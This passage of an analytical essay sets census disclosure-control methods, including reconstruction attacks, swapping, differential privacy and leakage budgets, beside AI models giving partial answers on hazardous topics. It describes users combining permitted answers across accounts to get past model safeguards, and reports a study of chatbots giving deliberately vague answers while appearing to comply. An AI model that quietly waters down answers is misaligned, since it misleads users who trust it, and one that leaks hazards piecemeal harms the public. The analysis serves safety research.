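The result for a snooper with commercial data is almost the same, at 95.4% of 587,000 matches, but it is less convincing. Abowd and colleagues used the census to check addresses, and included only people whom the commercial data placed on the correct block. A real snooper could not make that check and would also match people who had moved away, so the success rate would be lower, by an amount that Abowd and colleagues do not give.

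### What remains in dispute

Both sides now accept that anyone can use the tables to reconstruct most people's sex, age group, race and ethnicity, and that exact counts for very small areas make this easy. They disagree about how much the reconstruction matters.

Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer argue that swapping keeps the original answers safe because a snooper can reconstruct only the swapped file. This protection depends on how much the swapping changed the records. Abowd and colleagues found that 96.4% of the swapped records still agreed with the originals by age group, but only 74% did on blocks with fewer than ten people.

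Researchers also disagree about how much harm reconstruction could do. Ruggles and Van Riper point out that a person's age, sex and race are not very sensitive and are often available from sources such as voter registers. Abowd and colleagues reply that the same method could reveal whether a couple is in a same-sex marriage, whether a child is adopted, or whether a household has more people than its lease allows. But no one has yet tried to reconstruct these facts, and Muralidhar and Ruggles doubt that it can be done, because the bureau did not publish family relationships in the same detailed combinations as race and age.

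The critics also stress that there is no documented case of an outsider using census tables to reveal a named person's answers, and *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, makes the same point. Jarmin and colleagues answer that a snooper who succeeded would have no reason to announce it, and that the bureau's policy is generally not to confirm suspected breaches. Some organisations that distribute census data forbid users to claim that they have identified anyone. The absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that no one has succeeded, but it is still some evidence, because the tables have been public for so long.

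There is little independent evidence. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, identifies no other documented success in reconstructing records from real statistics that an agency had chosen in advance. A team from the University of Pennsylvania and Harvard has since reconstructed census records too, according to Penn Engineering's *U.S. Census data vulnerable to attack without enhanced privacy measures*. The blog *Ted is writing things* explains one way to do this, which is to run the reconstruction many times and see which records keep appearing. Those records are the most likely to be right, so a snooper can concentrate on them even if the rest are unreliable.

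The bureau replaced swapping with differential privacy, a method of adding controlled noise, for the 2020 census. A critic can accept the 95% figure and still think the bureau overreacted and gave up too much accuracy.

### What a separate check misses

The bureau had reviewed its 2010 tables and had strict rules for individual records, but it wrongly assumed that tables were safer than records, however many tables it published. Jarmin and colleagues conclude more generally that data that can accurately answer any number of questions are equivalent to the confidential file.

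The third premise of graded disclosure therefore fails if a holder checks only one answer at a time. The magician's secret could come out in the same way. A stagehand mentions that the cabinet has no hidden exit. The tour's accounts list one more performer than the programme does. A fan complains that the woman in the cabinet never comes out to sign autographs. Each disclosure has many innocent explanations, but a rival who learns of all three will probably think of a double. No one person gave the trick away, and the magician may not have known about any of the disclosures.

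Users can also combine answers under binary refusal, since a model that answers every harmless-looking question in full still gives out pieces. But graded disclosure releases pieces on topics where a refusal would have released none. A comparison between the two should therefore count everything a determined user could collect, including from several accounts or with help from other people.

The problem is also hard to fix afterwards. Abowd and colleagues considered going back to suppression using rules from the 1980 census, which would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables that states need for drawing voting districts. Even then, there would have been no complementary suppressions to stop readers from working out the missing figures.

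### How far the parallel goes

Census tables are unusually easy to combine because every count is an exact linear equation about one fixed file, and the equations all use the same categories. Answers in prose lack this structure. For example, one answer might be that an audience rarely questions its first assumption, and another that most stage illusions need fewer props than people think. A reader cannot subtract one from the other. The two answers may also rest on different assumptions, and one of them may be wrong. Dinur and Nissim's theorem is about counts of people in groups, so a developer cannot use it to work out how many partial answers are too many.

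That makes prose harder to exploit but also harder to check. Abowd and colleagues could calculate which census blocks had only one solution, but a developer has no comparable way to prove that a set of answers leaves several possibilities open.

A reader of prose may also need fewer pieces of information than a snooper using census tables, because the reader can fill gaps with skill and testing. A rival magician who has narrowed the trick down to a few methods can try each in rehearsal, but a snooper can't work out the race of a particular man in Alabama without the tables.

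The critics' distinction between reconstruction and reidentification also applies to hazardous knowledge. Just as a reconstructed record does no harm until someone attaches a name to it, a complete set of instructions does no harm until someone carries them out. If carrying them out is difficult, a developer can tolerate more accumulation than the eight-number example suggests. But if a misuser needs only the instructions, the only protection left is the piece of them that is still missing.

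## Limits on total leakage, and whether they extend to general knowledge

A holder who releases information in pieces needs to know how much the pieces reveal together. Differential privacy, which the Census Bureau adopted for its 2020 count, lets an agency work this out in advance. The agency limits how much each release can reveal about any one person, adds up the limits and stops releasing data when they reach a total it has chosen.

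A developer who could do the same for partial answers would no longer have to review each one in isolation. Whether this is possible depends on the fifth premise of graded disclosure, that protection designed for facts about individuals also works for general knowledge.

### Hiding one person in a count

Suppose an agency keeps a register of people with diabetes and wants to publish how many live in a certain town. A snooper already knows whether each resident is on the register, except for one woman. If the agency publishes the exact count, the snooper can subtract the others and learn whether she is on it. The agency therefore adds random noise to the count, and has to decide how much is enough.

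Under differential privacy, there is enough noise if the agency would have been almost as likely to publish the same figure without her record. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor give the exact condition in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be two sets of data that are identical except that one contains one extra person. Let *K* be the agency's random procedure and *S* any set of possible results. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*,

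Pr[*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

exp(ε) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power ε. If ε is zero, the results are equally likely with or without any particular person, so they reveal nothing about anyone and are useless. If ε is 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.105, so including the woman's record can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. A snooper who starts out 50% sure that she is on the register can end up at most 52.5% sure.

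For a simple count, agencies often draw the noise from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. With an ε of 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14. That hardly matters if 5,000 people in the town have diabetes, but it obscures a count of three.

The agency does not need to guess what the snooper knows, which was a serious difficulty with the older measures of risk. Jarmin and colleagues note that the guarantee holds even if everyone else reveals their own data. Unlike a coarse answer, a result published with this guarantee is also protected against better computers, because no calculation on it can increase its ε. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this property, which is called post-processing invariance.

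The guarantee weakens for groups. If *c* people want to hide a fact about all of them together, the bound becomes exp(*c*ε), which is 1.65 for a family of five and an ε of 0.1. For a large group, the bound is so high that it protects almost nothing. Dwork and Naor say this is intentional, because statistics are supposed to describe large groups.

### Adding up the losses

Suppose the agency answers the same question fifty times, with fresh noise each time. The snooper can average the answers, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 14 to 2. Differential privacy limits how much the answers reveal in total. If each answer has an ε of 0.1, all fifty together have an ε of at most 50 × 0.1, or 5. The same limit applies to fifty different questions about the same data.

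A total of 5 is a weak guarantee. Since exp(5) is about 148, a snooper who began with even odds could end up 99.3% sure. The snooper may learn much less, but the agency can't promise that from the total alone.

The values of ε add because the probabilities multiply. Two answers that can each change the snooper's odds by a factor of exp(0.1) can together change them by a factor of exp(0.2). The three harmless answers about the secret number from 1 to 8 show why this is a convenient way to keep count. Their separate risks did not add up to the total risk, but each answer doubled the misuser's chance of guessing the number. On a logarithmic scale, each answer costs ln 2, or about 0.69 units, and all three cost 2.08. The holder could have seen the total coming. (Those answers were exact, so no finite ε would cover them, but the arithmetic is the same.)

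A privacy-loss budget is a fixed limit on the total ε of all releases from the same data. With a budget of 5, an agency could publish fifty tables at 0.1 each, or five tables at 1 each, which would be more accurate. Jarmin and colleagues point out that different departments can plan their releases almost independently, as long as someone tracks the total. That was impossible with suppression, because each new table could expose a figure hidden in an old one.

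They also argue that an agency need not stop releasing data permanently when it reaches the limit, contrary to a common claim. Differential privacy measures the risk, and the agency decides what to do about it. The agency can weigh the added risk of each new release against its usefulness, and may decide that a particularly valuable table justifies exceeding the limit.

### Why no useful release can be completely safe

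Differential privacy protects less than many people would expect, and Dwork and Naor explain why this is unavoidable. They considered a stricter goal, which they credit to Dalenius, of having a database reveal nothing about a person that could not be learned without the database.

They proved that no useful database can meet this goal. Suppose a person's exact height is secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. A snooper has heard that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Neither the remark nor the average reveals much by itself, but together they give her height, whether or not she is in the database.

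The general proof works the same way. Suppose a database will publish a digit that nobody can predict, and a snooper wants to know a different, secret digit. Someone who knows both adds them and tells the snooper only the last digit of the sum. If the published digit is 7 and the secret is 4, the sum is 11 and the snooper is told "1". Before publication, the snooper learns nothing from this, because every secret digit is still equally likely. After publication, the snooper can work out that the sum was 11 and subtract 7 to get the secret. Any release from which people learn something they could not have predicted can serve as the key to a message like this. Dwork and Naor extend the proof to noisy releases with codes that tolerate errors.

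This proof shows that no useful release can guarantee protection against all possible background knowledge. It doesn't show that ordinary releases usually expose people. The snooper in the proof needs a very unusual piece of background knowledge, and Dwork and Naor themselves call the case "arguably contrived".

Dwork and Naor compare this with encryption, which can keep a message secret from an eavesdropper because only the recipient has the key to read it. In a database, the honest user and the snooper see the same figures, and there is "no decryption key to set them apart".

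Differential privacy gets around this by distinguishing between kinds of fact instead of kinds of reader. It hides facts that depend on one person's record and allows the release of facts that would be much the same without that record. Dwork (2011) illustrates this with a smoker called Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They would have risen whether or not she took part, so differential privacy does not protect her from the finding. She also benefits from the finding, because it leads her to try to quit.

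### When the general fact is the secret

Hazardous knowledge often falls on the unprotected side of this separation. For example, a survey might ask 10,000 stage magicians how they do the cabinet trick and find that 8,000 use twins. The surveyor adds noise with an ε of 0.1 and publishes a figure of 8,012. Each magician is well protected, because nobody can tell from this figure whether any particular magician uses twins, but every rival who reads it learns how the trick works.

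Lowering ε until the figure no longer gives away the trick would make the figure useless. To protect all 8,000 magicians as a group as well as an ε of 0.1 protects one, the surveyor would need an ε of 0.0000125. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 113,000, in a survey of 10,000 people.

Statistical agencies know that general facts can do harm, but they treat this as a separate problem from confidentiality. Jarmin and colleagues imagine that the Census Bureau finds that one of its products is used mainly by foreign intelligence agencies trying to manipulate American elections. The bureau would probably stop releasing the product, even if those agencies were using it only for general statistics and had learned nothing about any individual. Jarmin and colleagues describe this as a policy decision rather than a confidentiality one, so the bureau would consider refusing to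 release the product instead of applying its disclosure methods.

Differential privacy also assumes that removing one person's record removes most of what the data reveal about that person. Bai and colleagues give the example of a man who infects his family with a disease. His family's records still suggest that he was ill, even if the agency deletes his own. To hide his illness completely, the agency might have to make its release look much like one from an empty database, and the release would then be useless. General knowledge has this problem in an extreme form, because deleting one source rarely makes a fact unavailable.

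### Letting an expert name the secret

Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish*, offer a broader framework in which the secret can be almost anything. Someone who knows the subject specifies three things:

- the statements that need protection
- the pairs of statements that an attacker must not be able to tell apart
- the beliefs that attackers might hold before they see the release

For every pair of statements and every set of beliefs, the probability of each possible release if one statement is true must be at most exp(ε) times its probability if the other is true. An attacker who thought the first statement twice as likely as the second before the release will think it at most 2 × exp(ε) times as likely afterwards.

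This is flexible enough to describe a graded answer. In one of their examples, a hospital may reveal that Bob is ill but must not reveal whether he has cancer or AIDS. The protected statements can also concern totals, such as a company's sales. A magician could specify "the trick uses twins" and "the trick uses mirrors" as a pair. If the magician would give the hint about an unchecked assumption equally often with either method, the hint does not help a rival tell them apart. But if the magician would give it nine times in ten with twins and three times in ten with mirrors, hearing it triples the odds of twins over mirrors, and allowing that requires an ε of at least 1.1.

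Other researchers have developed this idea for general facts. *Attribute Privacy* (2020) uses Pufferfish to protect either a property of a whole dataset or a property of the population it came from. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) gives the example of a government that wants to publish a summary of its census while hiding facts about the population's finances. The mathematics can therefore treat a general fact as a secret, at least when a single party holds the data that would reveal it.

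But the holder again has to guess what attackers know. Kifer and Machanavajjhala write that assumptions about this are "absolutely necessary", because a guarantee without them would allow almost nothing to be released. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) makes the same point about attackers with arbitrary outside information. If the expert leaves out a plausible set of beliefs, the guarantee does not cover people who hold them.

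Pufferfish also lacks a simple rule for adding up the leakage from separate releases, which a budget needs. Bai and colleagues prove this with a procedure that reveals nothing when an agency runs it once but may reveal everything when it is run again. For example, a magician could hand out a card with two detailed explanations of a trick, one on the left that uses twins and one on the right that uses mirrors. One is the real method, and the other is a fake drawn at random from a large set of plausible ones. If the fakes are as varied as a rival would expect real methods to be, the rival can't tell which explanation is true. But if the magician then hands out a second card with a new fake, the explanation that appears on both cards is almost certainly the real one.

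Each card has an ε of zero by the Pufferfish definition, so a budget that simply added them would show no loss. Bai and colleagues prove that the losses add up properly only if the procedure also satisfies conditions much like those of differential privacy, and they show how to adapt existing differentially private methods to meet these conditions. That is useful for an agency with a table of records, but a developer would still need to work out what in general knowledge is equivalent to a record.

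Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023) respond differently to Dwork and Naor in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, arguing that a meaningful guarantee is possible if it protects only "local" facts, which are hard to predict even for someone who knows the population well. Such a guarantee can let through "global" facts, such as the average height of Lithuanian women.

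Saeidian and colleagues measure how hard a fact is to predict by its min-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of its most likely value. A whole number that is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 8 has a min-entropy of ln 8, or about 2.08. They prove that if a release leaks at most ε by their measure of leakage, nobody can use it to learn with certainty any fact whose min-entropy is above ε. This holds for a very wide range of prior beliefs.

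But they judge what is predictable by the true pattern in the population, which a particular attacker may not know. They acknowledge that an attacker with mistaken beliefs could learn a lot about a global fact, but say this is no cause for alarm because local facts stay safe. For hazardous knowledge, such learning is the main cause for alarm. For example, although the use of twins is obvious to anyone who knows the trade, the magician worries about a rival who lacks that knowledge.

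### A limit on what AI answers leak

The closest counterpart for language models is the information censorship framework in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025). The researchers found that answers a model's safeguards permitted could together help with a question the safeguards would have blocked. They therefore measure what a person learns from all the answers, rather than whether each one is acceptable.

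For each harmful question, the developer lists the answers that would count as impermissible knowledge. Suppose someone gives one of these a probability of *p* before using the model and *p*′ afterwards. The leakage is

*p*′ × ln(*p*′/*p*)

If several answers are impermissible, the developer adds up their leakages. If the model's responses are partly random, the developer takes the average.

The factor of *p*′ at the front makes the measure depend on how sure the person ends up. Going from 10% to 90% sure leaks 1.98 units. Going from 0.1% to 0.9% is also a ninefold increase, but it leaks only 0.02 units, because the person is still almost certainly wrong. Jarmin and colleagues acknowledge that differential privacy lacks this feature, and write that a tenfold rise in a snooper's confidence may be acceptable from a very low starting point but less so from a higher one.

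The safety condition is a limit on the worst case. A system meets the (*k*, ε) bound if the expected leakage from *k* exchanges is at most ε, whichever questions the person asks and whichever of a specified set of prior beliefs the person holds. Since there are far too many combinations of questions to check, Glukhov and colleagues prove a theorem that starts from a limit on single answers. If each answer leaks at most ε, then

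leakage from *k* answers ≤ *k*ε + dependence

The first term is the same sum as in differential privacy. The second measures how much each new answer has in common with earlier ones, beyond what the adversary's beliefs about the harmful question already account for. Glukhov and colleagues show that the second term is zero in some cases, for example when the harmful question has one true answer that completely determines all the model's responses.

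The magician's cards show why the second term matters. Each card on its own leaks nothing about whether the trick uses twins or mirrors, so the first term is zero however many cards the magician hands out. The whole leak comes from the real explanation, which the cards have in common. Partial answers about the same subject are likely to overlap in similar ways, because they draw on the same facts. A developer who added up the leakage of each answer and ignored this dependence could therefore be badly wrong, and the theorem gives no easy way to estimate the dependence for answers in prose.

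### Half a real answer

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same paper, describes a simple system that would meet the limit. The model gives its real answer with a probability equal to the permitted leakage divided by the worst-case leakage, capped at 1. Otherwise, it gives a safe response that leaks nothing, such as a blank.

Suppose a real answer leaks at most 2 units, roughly what someone gains by going from 10% to 90% sure. The developer sets a budget of 1 unit for ten answers and assumes the dependence is zero. Each answer may then leak 0.1 units on average, so the model gives a real answer one time in twenty (0.1 / 2 = 0.05). If a blank is worthless to honest users, they get a twentieth of the value of an unrestricted model.

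Someone who asks ten questions has a 60% chance of getting ten blanks, and on average receives half a real answer. That average is the budget of 1 divided by the leakage of 2 per real answer, so it would be the same if the budget had to cover a hundred questions or a million. If the developer makes the budget cover more questions, each one is just less likely to get a real answer.

The limit also holds only on average. When the model gives the worst-case answer, it leaks 2 units at once, twice the budget for all ten. That may be tolerable for a mild harm, but a low average offers little reassurance if one full answer could contribute to a disaster.

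Random withholding lies on the straight line between refusing and answering in full on a risk-utility map, so a good graded answer, such as the hint about an unchecked assumption, should do better. Random withholding is best seen as proof that a system can meet the limit, and as a baseline for other systems to improve on.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on how useful any system can be if it leaks at most ε per answer. They measure usefulness by how much an honest user learns about their own question:

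usefulness ≤ ε + *H* + *J*

*H* is how much of the honest user's question would remain unanswered for someone who knew the answer to the harmful question. *J* is how much an adversary learns from the response about permissible answers. The smallest total sets the limit, because the limit has to hold for every harmful question and every adversary the developer is worried about.

If the honest question is unrelated to the harmful one, *H* is large and the limit does not restrict what the honest user can learn. If both users want the same secret number from 1 to 8, and everything they could learn about it is impermissible, *H* and *J* are both zero, so the honest user can learn no more than ε, the same as the misuser.

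An honest user who needs to know only which half of the range the number is in faces the same limit, because anyone who knew the number would know the half. But this user needs only 0.69 units of information, while the misuser needs 2.08. With an ε of 0.7, the holder can tell the honest user everything they need and still withhold two-thirds of the information the misuser needs. Under the theorem, partial answers can therefore be useful, but only if honest users need less of the dangerous information than misusers do.

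### What a developer would have to know

A real budget for hazardous answers would require several things that a statistical agency either has or doesn't need.

The developer would have to know what users already believe. Under the leakage formula, a person who goes from 50% sure to certain gains 0.69 units, while one who starts with a one-in-a-million guess gains 13.8. If the developer considers only the first person, the ten answers that share a budget of 1 could each be real about one time in seven. Including the second person lowers that to about one time in 140. But the second person may be a novice who couldn't use the answer and the first an expert who could, so the developer would need a separate estimate of what people could do with what they learn.

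Someone also has to list the impermissible answers. An agency can do this because its secrets are the entries in its own file, but a developer may not know that a fact is dangerous until someone finds a use for it. By then the model may have revealed the fact many times, with none of those disclosures counted against the budget.

The developer would also have to recognise the same person across accounts, because the theorem covers *k* exchanges and somebody has to count them. A person with two accounts has two budgets, and so do two people who share what they learn. Agencies avoid this problem by assuming that everyone reads everything and keeping one budget for the whole world. A developer could do the same, but with a worst-case leakage of 2 units and a total budget of 1, the model would give an average of half a real answer to all its users combined.

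Finally, the developer would have to account for other sources. A census budget covers releases from one confidential file that only the census agency can publish from. No single organization controls general knowledge, so two companies that each allow 1 unit of leakage may together allow 2 or more. A developer could treat what is available elsewhere as part of the user's background knowledge and measure only what its own model adds. This is reasonable, but the background changes with every new book and model.

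For these reasons, I doubt a developer could truthfully say that its model's total leakage is below a certain number.

### The case for an imperfect limit

A limit can be worth having even if nobody can prove that it holds. Suppose a developer allows each account ten detailed answers a month on a sensitive topic. A malicious user who needs a hundred must open ten accounts or wait ten months. Either takes effort and gives the developer more chances to notice. That will deter some people, though not the most determined. An honest user with an occasional question may never reach the limit, but a researcher who works on the topic every day soon would.

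Keeping a rough count would also change how the developer reviews answers. In the eight-number example, the holder could have seen from a record of the first two answers that only two numbers were left. Even an incomplete record would help, and the reviewer doesn't have to express it in units of leakage.

A developer may trust the count too much. An agency can safely publish more detail because it has a proof that the total loss stays within its budget. A developer who gives more detailed answers because of a budget based on guesses might release more than it would with no budget. It would be safer to use the count only as a reason to hold back, not as evidence that another answer is harmless.

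A budget should work best for hazardous knowledge that most resembles an agency's data. The baker's spice mix is a general fact, since it would work in anyone's kitchen, but only the baker knows it and a rival can't easily work it out. If the baker also knows who is asking, a simple list of what each person has heard might be enough to protect it. But if the recipe is already in a dozen cookbooks, even a perfect record won't protect it.

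## Altered and vague answers: should the recipient be told?

Coarsening and suppression remove information but leave the remaining figures true. Perturbation changes the figures, by adding noise or swapping records, so an agency that uses it has to decide how much to tell readers about the changes. A developer whose model withholds information faces a similar decision. The model could give a false detail, leave the detail out without mentioning it, or indicate that something is missing.

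### Swapping households

In the censuses of 1990, 2000 and 2010, the US Census Bureau protected its tables with record swapping, which exchanges the locations of similar households. Suppose a block has only one Asian family, with two adults and three children. The bureau finds a household in another neighbourhood with the same numbers of adults and children, and swaps the two locations. The tables still give the right numbers of people and adults for both blocks, but they show the Asian family in the wrong place. A snooper who finds such a family in the tables can't be sure that it lives there.

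The bureau never published the share of households it swapped. Abowd and Hawes explain that agencies have usually kept such settings confidential, along with their effect on accuracy, to avoid undermining the method. If snoopers knew that the bureau had swapped only 2% of households, they could assume that most of their matches were genuine. (They would be less safe in assuming this about unusual households, which the bureau swapped more often.)

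The secrecy also kept honest users from knowing how the data had been altered. Ballesteros, Dwork and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census*, found that the bureau's documents were inconsistent about which characteristics two households had to share to be swapped. Some listed race, so a researcher who relied on them would have thought that swapping had not changed the number of Black residents on a block. But John Abowd, then the bureau's chief scientist, stated under oath that in 2000 and 2010 the households had to match only on the number of people and the number of adults.

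### What swapping did to the figures

The bureau has never released both the original and swapped versions of a census file, so outsiders cannot measure the effect of swapping directly. Ballesteros and colleagues wrote their own swapping program based on the bureau's publications, court documents and conversations with its staff. They ran it on invented households that fitted the published 2010 tables for five states, and swapped either 2% or 10% of them, which they considered the realistic range.

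Swapping made neighbourhoods look more racially mixed than they were, which can distort research on voting. Lawyers who enforce the Voting Rights Act need to know whether Black and white voters prefer different candidates. Ballots are secret, so analysts compare districts. Suppose a candidate wins 80% of the vote in a district that is 90% Black, and 20% in a district that is 10% Black. A straight line through these two points implies that 87.5% of Black voters and 12.5% of everyone else supported the candidate, a gap of 75 percentage points. If swapping changes the published Black shares to 85% and 15%, the same votes imply support of 93% and 7%, a gap of 86 points.

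Ballesteros and colleagues found a slight exaggeration of this kind in Alabama's 2018 election for lieutenant governor. Random noise instead made voters look less divided. Giving more weight to larger districts removed almost all the error caused by noise, but not the error caused by swapping. Analysts who assumed that the older censuses contained ordinary noise would therefore have corrected their results in the wrong direction.

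How swapping compares with the noise used in the 2020 census depends on which figures are compared. For small racial groups in rural counties, swapping 2% of households caused relative errors at least as large as those from the 2020 method. For counts by race on individual blocks, swapping at realistic rates caused less random variation than the 2020 method, so it probably also protected people less. Swapping left every area's total population correct, whereas the noise changed it slightly.

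These results describe a program that resembles the bureau's, and the real one may have behaved differently. The invented households were also built from published tables that already reflected the bureau's own swapping. But until 2020, according to Ballesteros and colleagues, people who used census figures tended to treat them as the plain truth.

### A mistake that nobody could see

Hidden protection can also conceal an agency's errors. Alexander, Davern and Stevenson (2010), in *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files*, compared the Census Bureau's public files of individual records with its published tables. For people aged 65 and over, the files and tables differed by as much as 15% in the number of men and women at particular ages. The bureau had misapplied a procedure meant to protect respondents, which affected data from the 2000 census and several years of two major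 surveys.

As well as distorting headcounts, the errors could have misled an economist about when Americans retire, because the files showed too few people working around retirement age and too many working at older ages. The files included no warning of this. Alexander and colleagues could detect the errors because the bureau had also published tables that did not contain them.

If the bureau had announced how much it meant to change the ages, any user could have noticed that the actual changes were much larger. Correcting such a file is awkward because anyone who kept the old version can compare the two and see which records changed.

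### Noise with published settings

For the 2020 census, the U.S. Census Bureau switched to differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the results. It published the program that adds random noise to the figures, and test files that showed the 2010 figures after the program had altered them. It kept only the random numbers secret.

Lin and Slavković explain in *Data Privacy in the AI Era and Implications for Survey Practice* why users need this information. A researcher's best estimate depends on both the published result and the method used to protect the data, because the method adds uncertainty that the researcher has to allow for. In the earlier example of income and spending, noise reduced the estimated effect to 83% of its true size. A researcher who knows how much noise the agency added can multiply the result by 1.21 and recover the true effect on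 average.

Publishing the method can also help snoopers, which was a good reason for secrecy when data were protected by swapping. Differential privacy removes much of this conflict between openness and protection, because its guarantee holds even if the snooper knows exactly how the method works.

But knowing the method doesn't always let people correct for it. After adding noise, the 2020 program adjusts the counts so that none is negative and smaller areas add up to larger ones. If a block has no Hispanic residents, the program can only get that count right or make it too high. Such errors are harder to allow for than simple noise. Ballesteros and colleagues used a simplified program for much of their work because the real one is difficult to run reliably, and a town planner is unlikely to do better.

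Many users objected to the loss of accuracy. Demographers reported large errors for rural areas and small racial groups, and others warned of distorted estimates of migration and of COVID-19 rates. Alabama sued to block the method. According to the NPR report *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Michigan Public, 2026), the case was eventually dropped and states across the country drew their voting districts with the noisy figures. The bureau had added no noise to the state totals that determine seats in Congress.

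Abowd and Hawes defend adding noise by arguing that an agency must balance privacy, accuracy and how much it publishes. It can publish a few figures that are both accurate and safe, but to publish a great many it has to give up some accuracy or some privacy. They also argue that this choice affects the whole country and should not be left to technical staff working in private.

Openness caused the bureau trouble, however. It swapped records in three censuses, and most users either did not know or did not mind. When it announced that it would add noise to the 2020 census, it was sued. The 2020 method also changed block counts more, but some of the anger was probably about learning that census figures had never been exact.

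### The 2026 ban

The dispute led to a ban on 4 June 2026, when the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, issued an order prohibiting the addition of noise to any new statistical product. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes coarsening the preferred method and suppression a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) interprets the ban as also covering swapping and synthetic data, and explains that noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. The 2020 figures remain unchanged.

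A reasonable argument for this policy is that readers of a coarse table can see what is missing and don't need to understand probability to avoid being misled. But banning noise does not guarantee more accurate figures. Rounding a count to the nearest ten, which the order allows, typically changes it by about 3. Noise with an ε of 1 typically changes it by about 1.4, and the change exceeds 5 in less than 1% of cases. Rounding does have the advantage that its error never exceeds 5.

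The main objection is that the bureau will have to publish less. Abowd told NPR that coarsening is "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically", and that most people who draw voting districts would probably find the resulting data unusable. Bureau officials conceded at an August conference that they would have to withdraw entire data sets, according to attendees' notes reported in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. Johnson and Bowen write in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order brings back something close to the 1980 census standards, which the bureau had called insufficient.

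The process was also less open than the one that led to the 2020 method. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) notes that the order took effect immediately, without public comment. A department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in its figures, but did not respond when asked for examples.

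It is too early to measure the effect on accuracy. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the order for an indefinite delay to the American Community Survey, the bureau's largest annual household survey. The bureau then scheduled the one-year figures for 29 October and said in December that it was working towards releasing the five-year figures in January 2027. It expects the survey to comply fully with the order by 2029 and plans to release a trial 2030 census product in mid-2027. A new administration could revoke the order before that census.

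### Why false answers work worse than noisy figures

The important difference between swapping and the 2020 noise is whether users could know how much accuracy they had lost. Suppose an agency reports that three people in a village have diabetes. A health official who knows that the noise often exceeds ten will ignore the figure, but one who thinks it is exact may decide that the village doesn't need a clinic.

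A deliberately wrong AI answer resembles a perturbed figure, but the main reason for perturbing figures doesn't apply to it. Noise does little harm to an economist who averages 200 incomes, but someone who asks a chatbot for one fact has nothing to average the altered answer with.

If the model altered its answer at random each time, a user could ask repeatedly and see which answer came up most often. The model would therefore have to repeat the same falsehood to everyone, and a suspicious user could still check that answer against a textbook or another model. The people most likely to be fooled are those who trust the model enough not to check.

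An answer that leaves something out without saying so contains no false statement, but it can mislead as badly as a false one. Suppose the baker's secret spice mix contains ground almonds. A customer asks what is in the cake, and the baker lists the flour, eggs, butter and sugar, leaving out the mix to protect the secret. The customer then serves the cake to a guest with a nut allergy. If the baker had said the list was incomplete, the customer could have asked about nuts.

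An openly incomplete answer is like a statistical table that marks a withheld figure with a D. The user gets the same information as from a silently incomplete answer, and also learns to look elsewhere for the rest.

### People liked the vague answers

Users may nevertheless prefer not to be told. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 480 Americans each rated eight exchanges with a chatbot, 3,840 in total. For each exchange, participants received a question and an innocent or malicious motive for asking it, then saw an answer written in advance. Half of the answers were complete. The rest were refusals of various kinds, or "partial compliance", which gave general information without usable detail.

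The table shows how each response changed the average rating on a seven-point scale, compared with a full answer.

| Response | Frustration | Helpfulness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | +2.85 | −3.68 | −2.63 |
| Refusal with reasons | +2.31 | −3.08 | −1.10 |
| Refusal with an alternative | +2.27 | −2.79 | −1.77 |
| Partial compliance | +1.11 | −1.42 | −0.94 |

Partial compliance cut the negative effect by more than half compared with a flat refusal on all seven of the study's measures. The motive assigned to participants made little difference.

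How strongly this supports graded disclosure depends on what the participants saw. Zheng and colleagues defined partial compliance as an answer that seems cooperative but is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and that doesn't say the model is refusing anything. They call the result an "illusion of compliance". Participants noticed that these answers were less complete than full ones, but rated them about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason. A feeling of transparency is therefore poor evidence that a model is being open.

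The study also couldn't measure the main drawback of hidden vagueness. Participants rated each answer immediately and never had to use it. Many of the questions were mild, such as requests for classic jokes or the benefits of a balanced diet, so little depended on the missing detail. A nurse who later discovered that a chatbot had been vague on purpose might rate it much lower.

None of the responses was a partial answer labelled as partial. The closest was the refusal with an alternative, which added about twice as much frustration as partial compliance did. But it began with a refusal and contained different information, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the frustration came from telling people that information was withheld. Researchers could test this by showing people the same partial answer with and without a sentence explaining that it omits some details, and asking for ratings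 before and after they try to use it.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that count against giving vague answers without saying so. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be open about declining a request, although Claude need not give its reasons. It treats giving a watered-down answer while pretending otherwise as a form of dishonesty. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models not to mislead users by default, including by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth.

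Both companies still let their models refuse to provide dangerous details. The partial compliance that Zheng and colleagues tested would break Anthropic's rule, and would probably break OpenAI's whenever the omission mattered to the user. The same answer with a clear notice that details were left out would satisfy both rules.

### Does a notice help the misuser?

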